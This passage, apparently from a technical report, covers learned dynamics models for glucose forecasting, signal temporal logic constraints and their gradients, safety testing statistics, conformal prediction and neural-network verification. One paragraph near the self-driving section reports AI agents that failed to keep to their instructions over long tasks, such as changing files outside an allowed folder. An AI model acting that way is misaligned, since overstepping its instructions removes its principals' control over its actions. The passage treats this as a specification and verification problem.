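Here ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest. In the first example, the network's proposed rate is 0.001·x per step. With V = x² and α = 0.002, the formula subtracts 0.002·x, leaving the true rate of recovery, −0.001·x, but only because α was chosen to fit. With α = 0.02, the network would predict an excess of about 1 mg/dL after a day, compared with a true excess of 15 mg/dL.

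Manek and Kolter learn V with a second network, whose weights are restricted to guarantee that V has no false low points where the system could get stuck. The guarantee is a hard constraint, so it holds from every starting state, even before training. On a simulated pendulum with eight links, an ordinary network's error increased over 999 steps, while the stable network's error rose at first and then fell. Part of this advantage is automatic because the real and predicted pendulums both come to rest.

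The guarantee rules out repeating cycles, such as a heartbeat, because a system on a cycle returns to an earlier state, and V cannot return to its earlier value if it always falls. It also rules out chaos and a second resting state, so the design suits systems that settle to a single resting state, such as a pendulum with friction.

Building a fixed resting level into a glucose forecaster could be dangerous. While an insulin pump's tube is blocked, glucose keeps rising, but the forecaster would predict a return to that level.

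Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (2020) extends the approach from a single resting state to larger sets of states. *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021) adapts it to models that advance in discrete time steps, including models with randomness.

A weaker guarantee may be more useful. Hess and colleagues describe a version of their network that limits how far its nonlinear part can push the state, so a rollout stays within bounds as long as the linear part shrinks the state. The network can still produce cycles or chaos, but they aren't guaranteed to match those of the system that produced the data.

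### Regimes that are not in the data

A system can also change its long-run behaviour abruptly, at a tipping point. Noise may push it out of one basin and into another. An outside condition may change too fast for the system to keep up. Or a slow change may remove the attractor altogether, as in the equation

dx/dt = c + x²

When c is −4, −1 or −0.25, the system has a stable resting state at −2, −1 or −0.5. The resting state rises gradually as c approaches zero and no longer exists once c is above zero, so x then grows without limit. If the recordings stop at c = −0.25, they show only a system settling at a slowly rising level. A network that has learned "return to the recent level" fits those recordings about as well as one that has learned the equation, but it will miss the unlimited growth that the other predicts.

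Durstewitz and colleagues describe a case where reconstruction succeeds. They trained a network on data from a simulated nerve cell with one slowly changing property. The data ended before the cell switched from bursts of activity to regular firing, but the network predicted the switch without being told about the changing property. This is a single simulated case, and the training data contained traces of the approaching change. They also cite a 2024 result that the problem is intractable in its most general form.

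A patient's first serious infection may come without any such warning. A network trained only on months without an infection can predict glucose with low error in other healthy months and still predict it wrongly during the infection.

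## How can a constraint on long-term behaviour be stated and trained in?

A model can have good long-run statistics and still break a specific requirement, such as bringing glucose back to 70 mg/dL within 15 minutes of a low. To train a network on such a requirement, a designer must write it precisely enough for a computer to check, then turn the check into a number that training can improve. Designers usually do this with signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language that Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004.

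### Scoring five glucose readings

The smallest part of an STL rule is a predicate, which compares a measured quantity with a threshold. The operators "always", "eventually" and "until" extend predicates over a window of time. Every rule also has a robustness, a number that is positive if the signal satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *GradSTL*, build it up as follows:

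| Part of a rule | True when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| G ≥ 70 | The reading is at least 70 | G − 70 |
| Not A | A is false | Minus the score of A |
| A and B | Both are true | The lower of the two scores |
| A or B | At least one is true | The higher of the two scores |
| Always A | A is true at every sample in the window | The lowest score of A in the window |
| Eventually A | A is true at some sample in the window | The highest score of A in the window |
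| A until B | B is true at some sample, and A at every sample up to it | At each sample, the lower of B's score there and A's lowest score so far; then the highest of these |

Suppose five readings, taken five minutes apart, are 95, 88, 74, 66 and 72 mg/dL. Their margins above 70 are 25, 18, 4, −4 and 2. The robustness of the constraint "always at least 70" is the lowest of these margins, −4.

A looser rule is "whenever glucose is below 70, it must return to 70 or more within three steps". Since "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", the score at each reading is the higher of the reading's own margin and the highest margin from that reading to three steps later.

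| Reading | Own margin | Best margin within three steps | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 88 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 74 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 66 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 72 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

"Whenever" means the rule must hold at every reading, so its robustness is the lowest number in the last column, +2. The five readings therefore satisfy this rule, although they break the other one.

If the recording had stopped at 66, this method would have scored the second rule at −4, even though glucose still had 15 minutes to recover. The signal must therefore cover the whole period the rule applies to. The glucose benchmark's LSTM forecasts only twelve steps, so checking a two-week rule would take a 4,032-step rollout, and errors would build up along the way.

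Some clinical rules, such as "fewer than 4% of readings below 70 in two weeks", are awkward to write in STL because it has no operator for counting. A designer can add a special score for this rule. The rule allows at most 161 low readings out of 4,032, so it holds exactly when the 162nd-lowest reading is at least 70, and that reading minus 70 can serve as the robustness.

Checking a rule only at the samples also leaves the time between them unchecked. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that a rule can wrongly pass or wrongly fail as a result. Glucose could dip to 68 between two readings of 71, so an "always" rule passes when it shouldn't. An "eventually" rule can fail because the event happened between two samples.

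### Turning the score into a loss

Palanques-Tost, Krasowski and colleagues (2025), in *STL-based Optimization of Biomolecular Neural Networks for Regression and Control*, use a simple loss:

L = Σ max(0, −ρ)

ρ is the robustness of one trajectory, and the sum runs over all trajectories in the training set. The five readings above would add 4 to the sum under the first rule and nothing under the second. A satisfied rule adds nothing, so a large margin on one trajectory can't offset a violation on another.

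The networks are simulated designs for computing with chemical reactions inside cells. In one task, the network had to signal an imbalance between two proteins within a set time. Seven of ten training runs from different random starts converged, and those seven satisfied the rule in every test case. Such a loss needs no target curve, which is its main advantage when examples of the right behaviour are scarce.

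A forecaster would be trained to minimise its forecast error plus a penalty for breaking the rule, which makes the rule a soft constraint. This suits only rules that the true data obey, such as a limit on how fast glucose can change. Real glucose sometimes falls below 70 mg/dL, so if the rule were "always at least 70", the easiest way to reduce the penalty would be to stop predicting lows.

### One reading gets the whole gradient

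The robustness of "always at least 70" on the five readings depends only on the lowest, 66. Raising any of the other four slightly doesn't change the robustness, so their gradients are zero. Uzun and Açıkmeşe call this locality. If a controller keeps glucose near 60 for five hours, each training step corrects only the lowest of the 60 readings from that period. Uzun and Açıkmeşe also describe masking, where one part of a compound rule determines the robustness and the other parts don't affect it.

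Replacing the minimum with something smoother isn't straightforward. Kogkalidis (2026), in *Backward through Time, Algebraically*, compares ways of scoring temporal rules, many of which give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose "glucose is safe" has a value of 0.99 at each of a day's 288 readings. Three standard ways of computing "always" then behave very differently:

| How "always" combines the values | Score for the day | Gradient |
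|---|---|---|
| Take the lowest | 0.99 | One reading gets all of it |
| Subtract every shortfall from 1, stopping at 0 | 0 | No reading gets any |
| Multiply the values | 0.055 | Every reading gets about 0.056, and less as the window grows |

Kogkalidis cites a theorem that all continuous versions of "and" on this scale are built from these three types, so a designer can't avoid the choice by finding another continuous formula.

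Chevallier and colleagues use a smooth minimum and maximum on the ordinary robustness scale:

max_γ(a, b) = γ·ln(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ)),  min_γ(a, b) = −max_γ(−a, −b)

The number γ sets the amount of smoothing. With γ = 5, "always at least 70" scores −6.1 on the five readings instead of −4, and the gradient spreads to the readings near the threshold.

Smoothing changes the meaning of the rule. Suppose glucose must reach 70 at some point in a window of five readings, and all five are 66. The exact robustness is −4. The smooth maximum adds γ·ln 5, or about 8, for the five-way tie, so the score is +4 and the rule is counted as satisfied even though glucose never reached 70.

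*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) shows that "until" rules naturally produce such ties. If a car enters a forbidden zone before a window opens, it has broken the rule by the same amount whichever moment in the window we consider. In the paper's simulation of a small vehicle, an optimiser using the smooth score returned a path that broke the rule.

Subtracting the largest possible excess prevents false passes, but the smoothing still gives every sample some of the gradient. A long window contains many harmless samples, which leave a smaller share for the samples that violate the constraint. In a simulation of a robot arm working beside a person, lengthening the task from 10 to 80 seconds cut the violating samples' share of the gradient from 0.22 to 0.04.

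Damera and colleagues propose a different approximation. For a minimum over margins zᵢ, it gives each sample the weight

pᵢ = max(0, −zᵢ − θ)/γ

with θ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. Samples far enough from the minimum get exactly zero. The table applies both kinds of smoothing to the five readings, with γ = 5 for the logarithmic version and γ = 10 for the sparse one.

| Reading | Share of gradient, exact minimum | Share, logarithmic smoothing | Share, sparse smoothing |
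|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 88 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 74 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 66 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.8 |
| 72 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Robustness | −4 | −6.1 | −4.4 |

The difference grows with the length of the window. Suppose one reading is 69 mg/dL and all the others are 71, and we set both methods to a worst-case error of 5 mg/dL. With logarithmic smoothing, the 69 gets 3% of the gradient over a day but 0.7% over two weeks, while the sparse version gives it 20% over either window.

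The sparse score also never exceeds the exact one, so a positive sparse score guarantees that the sampled signal satisfies the rule. In the robot-arm task, the violating samples received all of the gradient at every length tested. However, these experiments optimised paths, and Damera and colleagues claim faster progress only for optimisers that rely on the gradient alone. It is not yet known whether the method also trains better networks.

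Uzun and Açıkmeşe favour a score based on averages, which has the correct sign and deliberately spreads the gradient over many samples. This avoids locality, but Damera and colleagues calculate that the violating samples' share of the gradient again shrinks as the window grows. Their objection seems serious for a rule about two weeks of glucose, where the concern is a short low.

### Satisfying an "if" by avoiding it

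Consider a network that produces both a glucose forecast and an insulin dose, and the rule "if the forecast is below 70 mg/dL, insulin delivery is below 0.05 units". Suppose the network forecasts 66 mg/dL and gives 1 unit. The rule's score is the larger of two margins, 66 − 70 = −4 for the forecast and 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 for the dose. The dose's margin is larger, so the gradient goes to the dose, and training teaches the network to give less insulin.

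If glucose is instead expressed in millimoles per litre, the unit that many countries use, the margin of −4 mg/dL becomes −0.22. This is higher than −0.95, so the gradient goes to the forecast, and training teaches the network to predict that no low is coming. Changing the units leaves the allowed behaviour the same but makes training teach the opposite remedy. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the size of a robustness score depends on the units.

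Rescaling each quantity by its normal range makes the scores more comparable, but training still rewards a network for never triggering an "if" rule. It is safer to compute the trigger from measured glucose, which the network can't alter by changing its forecast. A trigger that is a learned concept, such as "meal", can't be computed this way.

### A verified score and a corrected forecast

Chevallier and colleagues built GradSTL to avoid programming errors in the rule itself. They defined STL and its smooth robustness in Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and generated the working code automatically from those definitions. GradSTL handles nested rules, "until" and irregular sampling by moving through the signal one sample at a time and subtracting the elapsed time from both ends of the window. If a rule applies 5 to 10 seconds ahead and the next sample comes 2.3 seconds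 later, the window becomes 2.7 to 7.7 seconds.

In one case study, a hospital robot must spend 5 seconds at a medicine cabinet, then 5 seconds at a patient's bedside, and return to its dock within 50 seconds. It must also obey a speed limit and avoid the furniture. The software started with straight lines through the room, sampled at 50 points, and adjusted them 500 times. The final path met these requirements.

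Here the optimiser adjusted the points of one path and didn't train a network's weights, so it would have to start again if someone moved the bed. One proof shows that the code computes the right derivative. Another shows that the sign of the score is correct in the limit as γ goes to zero, but this doesn't rule out false passes at the non-zero γ that smoothing needs. Neither proof shows that training will find a solution.

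An older system, by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *STLnet*, does train forecasters. Before training, it expands each STL rule into a list of alternatives, each of which sets an allowed range for every time step. When the network's forecast breaks the rule, a "teacher" finds the closest sequence that fits one of the alternatives. For "always at least 1, and at some point after the first step at most 5", it changes the forecast 0, 6.1, 7.2, 0.5 to 1, 6.1, 7.2, 1. The loss combines the distance from the true sequence with the distance from the corrected one:

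L = β·(distance to true sequence) + (1 − β)·(distance to corrected sequence)

After training, the network can run alone, or the teacher can correct each of its forecasts once more. Ma and colleagues tested both versions on synthetic data built to obey the rules. The table shows the share of forecasts that satisfied the rule.

| Network and type of rule | Ordinary training | Trained with the teacher | With a final correction too |
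|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, limited resources | 92.0% | 98.3% | 100% |
| LSTM, limited change between steps | 75.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| LSTM, unusual cases | 59.5% | 61.9% | 100% |
| Transformer, unusual cases | 20.1% | 20.3% | 100% |

Training worked well for the rules about limits but had little effect in unusual cases, where there were few examples. Nearly all the improvement in those cases came from the final correction, which reduced the transformer's forecast error from 8.33 to 2.66. The network itself had learned almost nothing about the rule. This matters for safety because safety rules are usually meant for unusual cases.

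Ma and colleagues also forecast six air pollutants from 1.3 million hourly records in Beijing. The average share of forecasts that satisfied the rules rose from 20% to over 70%. Forecast error hardly changed at five steps ahead but fell from 162 to 132 at 18 steps. Known limits plausibly help most where the data are least useful for predicting what comes next.

The final correction is a hard constraint, but it can make a forecast less accurate even when the true values satisfy the rule. Suppose glucose must be at least 70 in one or both of the next two readings. The network forecasts 68 and 67, and the true values are 66 and 75. The smallest correction raises the 68 to 70, which increases the total squared error from 68 to 80. This can happen because an "eventually" rule can be satisfied in several ways, and the smallest correction may change the wrong reading. Projection onto simple limits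 can't increase the squared error if the true values are within those limits.

The number of alternatives can also grow very quickly. The rule "whenever below 70, back within three steps" gives up to four alternatives at each reading, which makes more than 10¹⁷⁰ combinations over a day. Ma and colleagues remove redundant ones before training, but the approach is still much easier to apply to short windows.

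Newer work often trains a controller by reinforcement learning instead. *TGPO* (2025) does this for STL tasks, using a learned critic to pick promising times for the events in a rule. Averaged over ten tasks and seven random seeds, it trained in about the same time as the leading alternatives and roughly two to six times faster than a recurrent network.

### Rules without a deadline

Every rule so far has applied to a fixed time window. Without one, a finite recording often isn't enough to tell whether a rule holds. A single reading below 54 disproves "glucose never falls below 54", but no number of days without one proves it. "The patient eventually recovers" can be proved by one recovery but not disproved by any amount of waiting, because the patient could still recover later.

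Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved a consequence of this for learning. Their result concerns linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the same temporal operators as STL but works with true-or-false statements and needs no deadlines. A learner tries actions in an unknown environment with finitely many states, then proposes a way of acting. They call a rule learnable if some algorithm can, in every such environment and with probability at least 1 − δ, find a way of acting whose chance of satisfying the rule is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials may grow only moderately with the size of the environment and the precision demanded.

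They prove that a rule is learnable in this sense if and only if one can always tell whether it holds within a fixed number of steps.

A medical version of their argument uses two pump settings. One never causes a severe low, and the other causes one with probability p each day. Nobody knows which is which. Until a severe low happens, the learner can only guess, so it needs at least

N ≥ ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p)

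days of trials. For 90% confidence, that is 16 days if p is 0.1, but about 16,100 days, or 44 years, if p is 1 in 10,000. Since p is unknown and could be smaller still, no number of trials chosen in advance is enough.

The difficulty disappears if the rule has a deadline. If the rule covers only the next 30 days and p is 1 in 10,000, the wrong setting has just a 0.3% chance of breaking it, so a learner that has to come within 1% of the best result can choose either setting. Without a deadline, the wrong setting is certain to break the rule eventually.

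Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on such an example and found that the number of trials needed for 90% reliability rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that learning fails in most real environments, and knowing a minimum value for p makes a guarantee possible again. Other researchers change the goal, for instance by giving less weight to distant events. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes several of these goals as proxies, which match the original rule only in a limit that no algorithm reaches. For an insulin pump, a rule that covers a stated period is more honest, because no trial could support a promise that something will never happen.

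### When the network's actions change its inputs

A network that satisfies a rule on every recorded night can still break it on its first night in use. Suppose an old controller kept a patient at 130 mg/dL, and a new network, tested on the same records, gives 0.1 unit more insulin at each five-minute step. Each dose is close to the old one, and the recorded glucose stays at 130 because the new doses can't change it. So the rule "always at least 70" has a robustness of +60 on these records.

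In use, the extra insulin totals 2.4 units over two hours. For the invented patient, whose glucose falls by 30 mg/dL per unit, that eventually lowers glucose by 72 mg/dL, to 58 mg/dL, and the robustness to −12. A good network would reduce the dose as glucose fell, but we can't tell from the recordings whether this one does, because they contain no night on which its own doses caused a fall.

Statistical guarantees have the same problem. Li and colleagues learn STL rules from labelled signals, with a guaranteed rate of correct answers. The guarantee assumes that new signals come from the same distribution as the calibration signals, but a controller that changes a patient's glucose also changes the distribution of new signals.

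The alternative is to train the network in a closed loop, where its outputs affect its later inputs. Palanques-Tost and colleagues connected their network to a simulation of chronic inflammation and trained it to reduce the inflammation without weakening the response to infection. They varied the starting conditions and the properties of the simulated disease so that the network would not be tuned to a single simulated patient. This training exposes the network to the consequences of its own actions, but only as accurately as the simulator models them.

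### Red lights and school buses

Self-driving cars show how such rules fail in practice. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after reports that cars using it had run red lights. That month, it also opened an investigation of Waymo's driverless taxis after one in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. In December 2025, Waymo filed a software recall over how its taxis behaved around stopped school buses.

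In STL, the school-bus rule could be

always (bus signalling ahead → eventually within b seconds (car stopped until signal off))

where b allows time to brake. Suppose a car's speed is 4, 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3 metres per second in six successive seconds, and the bus turns off its signal in the last one. Count the car as stopped at 0.1 metres per second or less. A rule that only requires the car to stop at some point has a robustness of +0.1. With b = 2, the full rule has a robustness of −2.9 in the first second, because the car moved off too early.

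STL gives every "until" a time window, so a car that correctly waits behind a bus for longer than the window would break even this version of the rule. To prevent this, the designer has to add "or stay stopped for the whole window". The rule also applies only if the system recognises the bus and its signal.

It is hard to say how much these cases count against learned networks. Tesla describes recent versions of its system as a neural network that turns camera images into driving commands while a human driver supervises. Waymo says its system combines learned models with a separate check on the planned path. An investigation doesn't establish which part was at fault, or even that there was a defect. The recall is stronger evidence because the company itself reported the problem, but a wrong rule in the checking software could produce the same behaviour as a badly trained network.

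AI agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps, raise a similar problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) discusses agents that did not keep to their instructions over long tasks. An instruction such as "don't change anything outside this folder" is an "always" rule that covers every action until the task ends. If each action had a 99.9% chance of complying, independently of the others, an agent would complete 1,000 actions without a violation only 37% of the time. Each action also changes what the agent sees next, just as an insulin dose changes later glucose readings. A folder boundary is easy to check, but "don't go beyond what I asked for" has no obvious predicate, so someone must define what counts as going beyond the request before its robustness can be computed.

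## What can testing and proof show about the safety of such a network?

Somebody has to decide whether a network is safe enough before a pump doses insulin on its forecasts. An engineer can check an ordinary program by looking for the line that would give a wrong dose, but a trained network has no such line. The evidence has to come from trials, proofs about the network's outputs, or monitoring in use.

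### Three million clean days

Suppose a pump has the same small chance p of causing a dangerous low on each day of use, and the days are independent. The chance of n days without a dangerous low is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean days, testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The largest p they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

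because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean days, the true rate could still be 1 in 100. Showing a rate below one in a million patient-days takes three million clean days, or about 8,200 patient-years. If one failure occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million days.

If a network ran without failure on all 1,228 patient-years in the MetaboNet collection, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about one failure in 150,000 days. Researchers could use these records to test an alarm but not a new controller, because the controller's doses would have changed the readings.

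*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The human rate in the United States was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

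Real test days are not independent, so the formula can understate the risk. Suppose a network works perfectly for 99% of patients but causes a dangerous low every ten days, on average, in the other 1%. Its average rate is 1 in 1,000 patient-days. A trial with 100 patients has a 37% chance of including none of the vulnerable ones. It would then record 36,500 clean days in a year, and the formula would give a bound of about 1 in 12,000. Following the same patients for ten years wouldn't help. The testers would need at least 299 patients for a 95% chance of including one who is vulnerable.

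Counting five-minute forecasts instead of days adds even less evidence. Two neighbouring inputs to the benchmark's LSTM share 179 of their 180 readings, so after a good forecast from one, a good forecast from the other is almost no new evidence.

Software updates are a further problem, because retraining changes the network's weights and the existing safety record was collected on the old version. A company that updates its network every three months would need about 33,000 patients to collect three million days of data before the next update. It could reuse some of the old evidence if it knew that the update had not changed the dangerous behaviour, but that is hard to establish when nobody can interpret the network.

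Testers can save time by concentrating on difficult cases. If all dangerous failures happened on the 1% of days with hard exercise, 30,000 exercise days without one would be enough to bound the overall failure rate at one in a million. But the testers would have to know that failures happen only on those days. They might see why if the model is readable, but otherwise they have to guess, and the test would miss a failure on an ordinary night.

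### A margin of error for any model

Conformal prediction is a way of putting a margin of error around a model's forecasts without knowing anything about how the model works. The user sets aside some cases that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and records the size of the model's error on each. If there are n such errors and the user accepts a miss rate of α, the margin d is the kth smallest error, where

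k = ⌈(n + 1)·(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration errors and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 38 mg/dL, a forecast of 110 becomes the interval from 72 to 148. When the old and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being within the margin.

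This argument requires no assumptions about the network, which makes the method attractive for opaque models. The assumption about the data is harder to meet, because consecutive glucose readings aren't independent, and a first serious infection, or any other situation missing from the calibration data, changes the distribution.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If about 2% of readings are below 70 mg/dL, as in the low-glucose alert data described earlier, the intervals could miss all of them and still cover 95% of readings overall, provided they covered 97% of the rest. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a guarantee for each input is much stronger and is hard to achieve without assumptions about the distribution.

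They use the method to check whole simulations against STL rules. The user chooses a range of conditions, such as meal times and sizes, and says how likely each is. The software draws conditions at random, simulates them, and records the rule's robustness in each run. It then fits a quick approximation that predicts robustness from the conditions, and uses conformal prediction to find the approximation's margin of error. If the lowest predicted robustness minus the margin is above zero, the software labels the whole range safe, meaning the rule holds with at least 95% probability. If the highest prediction plus the margin is below zero, it labels the range unsafe. Otherwise it splits the range into smaller ones and repeats the process.

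One test used a neural network lane-keeping controller, which had to keep the vehicle close to the centre of the lane after an initial correction. The software labelled 77% of the starting conditions safe and 22% unsafe, and left under 1% undecided.

In the diabetes test, a simulated adolescent ate two to five meals a day, and glucose had to stay below an upper limit for 24 hours. This tested the simulated patient's treatment, not a glucose-forecasting network. With a strict limit and two meals, the software labelled 54.55% of the conditions unsafe, close to the 52.47% that Fan and colleagues found by sampling. With a looser limit, it labelled every condition safe for any number of meals, but sampling found 6.6% of the conditions unsafe with five meals, above the 5% that the guarantee allows.

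The likely reason is that the diabetes test used only ten simulations for each range. The method as described reserves half of them for calibration, which gives five calibration errors, but the formula uses the sixth smallest, which doesn't exist. Even all ten would have been too few, because a 95% guarantee needs at least 19. Fan and colleagues say their method can potentially give the required guarantee with any number of samples, but with fewer than 19 the only valid margin is infinite.

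By the same arithmetic, guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a million requires errors from at least 999,999 calibration examples. Conformal prediction therefore needs a very large amount of data to cover rare failures, as failure-free testing does. It is better suited to moderate guarantees, such as a 90% or 95% range on a glucose display, than to claims about disasters.

### Proving a bound for every input

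A trial covers the inputs that happened to occur. Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a given set, including ones nobody has recorded. Take a tiny network that forecasts glucose from an insulin dose u between 0 and 2 units:

ŷ = 100 − 10·ReLU(u) + 10·ReLU(u − 1)

Suppose we want to prove that the forecast never exceeds 105 mg/dL. The simplest method works through the network one layer at a time, calculating the range of each layer's outputs from the range of its inputs. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. The forecast therefore lies between 100 − 20 + 0 = 80 and 100 − 0 + 10 = 110. Since 110 is above 105, this doesn't prove the claim.

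The claim is true, though. The value 110 would need the first ReLU to be 0 and the second to be 1, which no single dose can produce. The calculation forgot that both depend on u. Splitting the doses at 1 unit solves the problem:

| Doses | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Range for the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 80 to 110 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 90 to 100 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 80 to 100 |

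Neither half goes above 100, so the claim holds for every dose from 0 to 2. The ranges are still wider than necessary (the forecast never actually falls below 90), but they always contain the true values. A successful check is therefore a proof, but a failed one may mean only that the ranges were too wide.

Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of cases a complete search may have to consider, so 300 of them could produce about 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but no known algorithm settles every verification question in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

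This is a worst-case result, and good verifiers avoid most of the cases. They bound each unit by straight lines in the inputs instead of by fixed numbers, which preserves much of the cancellation that the simple method loses, and split only where the bounds are too loose. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe seven tools competing on 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines line-based bounds with splitting. These are some of the problems:

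| Task | Adjustable numbers in the network | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
| Image recognition with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image recognition with VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The numbers are the sizes of the networks used in the competition, and the tools can't necessarily prove anything useful about networks of those sizes. Some of the questions about VGGNet16 involve changing only one pixel of an image. The transformers' designers kept them narrow and only two or three layers deep because transformers are difficult to verify. VNN-COMP scheduled its next round for July 2026 in Lisbon, so the tools may have improved since these results.

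The aircraft-part problem is the closest to a glucose forecaster. Its convolutional networks read several sensors over a window of time. One of the claims to be proved is that the output moves in the right direction when an input shifts by 5% to 20%. A proof of this claim covers only one recorded example and inputs close to it, not every possible flight.

The benchmark's glucose LSTM has about 200,000 weights, which would put it within the size range of those networks. It is probably harder to verify, because it repeats its update 180 times and multiplies its state by gates at each step, which can make the bounds progressively looser. Several of the tools accept recurrent networks, but Kaulen and colleagues list no recurrent networks among the competition's problems.

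The verifier can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and it includes one set of problems meant to test the verifiers themselves. When verifiers disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

### Does more insulin always lower the forecast?

Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, applied range propagation to the insulin rule. They trained several kinds of network on data from real patients and checked whether more insulin could ever raise the glucose forecast. Networks trained in the usual way were accurate but broke the rule. The researchers then trained networks that satisfied it, with little loss of accuracy.

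Such a proof can compare two identical copies of the network. Both receive the same history, except that the second copy's input includes more insulin, and the verifier tries to prove that the second forecast is never higher than the first. A successful proof would be stronger evidence than the bolus test by Zhang and colleagues, which added insulin only at moments in the recorded data.

A proof's value still depends on the set of inputs it covers. If each of twelve glucose readings can take any value from 70 to 180 mg/dL, the set includes a curve that jumps between 70 and 180 every five minutes. If a network breaks the rule only on such impossible curves, the violation is harmless. Limiting the change between readings removes the most extreme of these curves, but no one has a formula for exactly the histories that a living patient can produce. The chosen set may therefore leave out histories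 that real patients produce, or include impossible ones on which a good network fails.

A successful proof also leaves the size of the effect open, since a network that ignores insulin passes too.

### Sixteen days for one property

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) shows how such proofs fit into a larger argument. A safety assurance case starts with a claim, such as "this insulin controller is safe and effective", and breaks it into smaller claims until each has its own evidence. In the paper's case, one of these claims is that the dosing algorithm is safe if the glucose forecasts are accurate. The other is that the forecasts are good enough, which depends on further claims about the network, its training and its data.

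Bagheri and colleagues trained a tiny forecaster, with only 422 parameters, on simulated patients. It took 36 numbers covering an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data, and passed them through two layers of eight neurons to six outputs covering the next half hour. They measured an RMSE of 3.03 mg/dL, well under their limit of 12.

They then tried to prove that the network followed basic physiology across the full range of values in the data, but every property failed. They concluded that high precision doesn't necessarily show that an algorithm is correct. The low error is also less impressive than it looks, because 99.75% of the simulated readings were in the normal range.

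To get some proofs, they narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error. They also checked a larger network, with 128 and 64 neurons in its first two layers. The table shows six of the narrowed properties, each about the forecast for half an hour ahead.

| Insulin or food entered | Recent glucose (mg/dL) | Claim about the forecast | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
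| Insulin of 5, at the first step | 212–230 | At most 230 | Violated | Holds |
| Insulin of 5, at the last step | 211–220 | At most 230 | Holds | Holds |
| Insulin of 5, at the last step | 212–222 | Below 220 | Holds | Violated |
| Meal of 20, at the last step | 180 | Above 210 | Violated | Holds |
| Meal of 20, at the last step | 180 | Above 200 | Holds | Holds |
| Meal of 20, at the last step | 180–183 | Above 200 | Violated | Holds |

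The small network violated the last property when the glucose range was widened from exactly 180 to 180–183. Each network also satisfied a property that the other violated, although Bagheri and colleagues found very similar errors when they varied the number of neurons. A proof for one version of a forecaster therefore doesn't necessarily hold for the next.

The proof in the second row is valid, but it doesn't show that the network has learned anything about insulin. A forecaster that ignored insulin and repeated the last reading would forecast at most 220, so it would also pass. Choosing the thresholds after seeing failures means a proof establishes even less, because the claims then describe what the network does instead of what a patient needs.

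Proof time was another limit. One property is that forecast glucose changes by no more than 20 mg/dL between neighbouring steps. Proving this for the larger network, with recent glucose between 109 and 180 mg/dL, took 16 days. That network has roughly 13,400 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the benchmark's LSTM. Verifiers have improved since 2022, so the same proof may be much quicker now.

A requirement can also be wrong. Bagheri and colleagues list a requirement that the controller "infuses additional insulin while the blood glucose level is below a target level". This is presumably a slip, since extra insulin would lower blood glucose further. A verifier would not detect the mistake, and a controller proven to meet this requirement would be dangerous.

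The assurance case is still useful because it shows gaps that a single accuracy figure would not. Bagheri and colleagues record that their data include no exercise and no elderly patients, and that they left the argument about the forecaster's behaviour in the finished device for later work.

### Closing the loop

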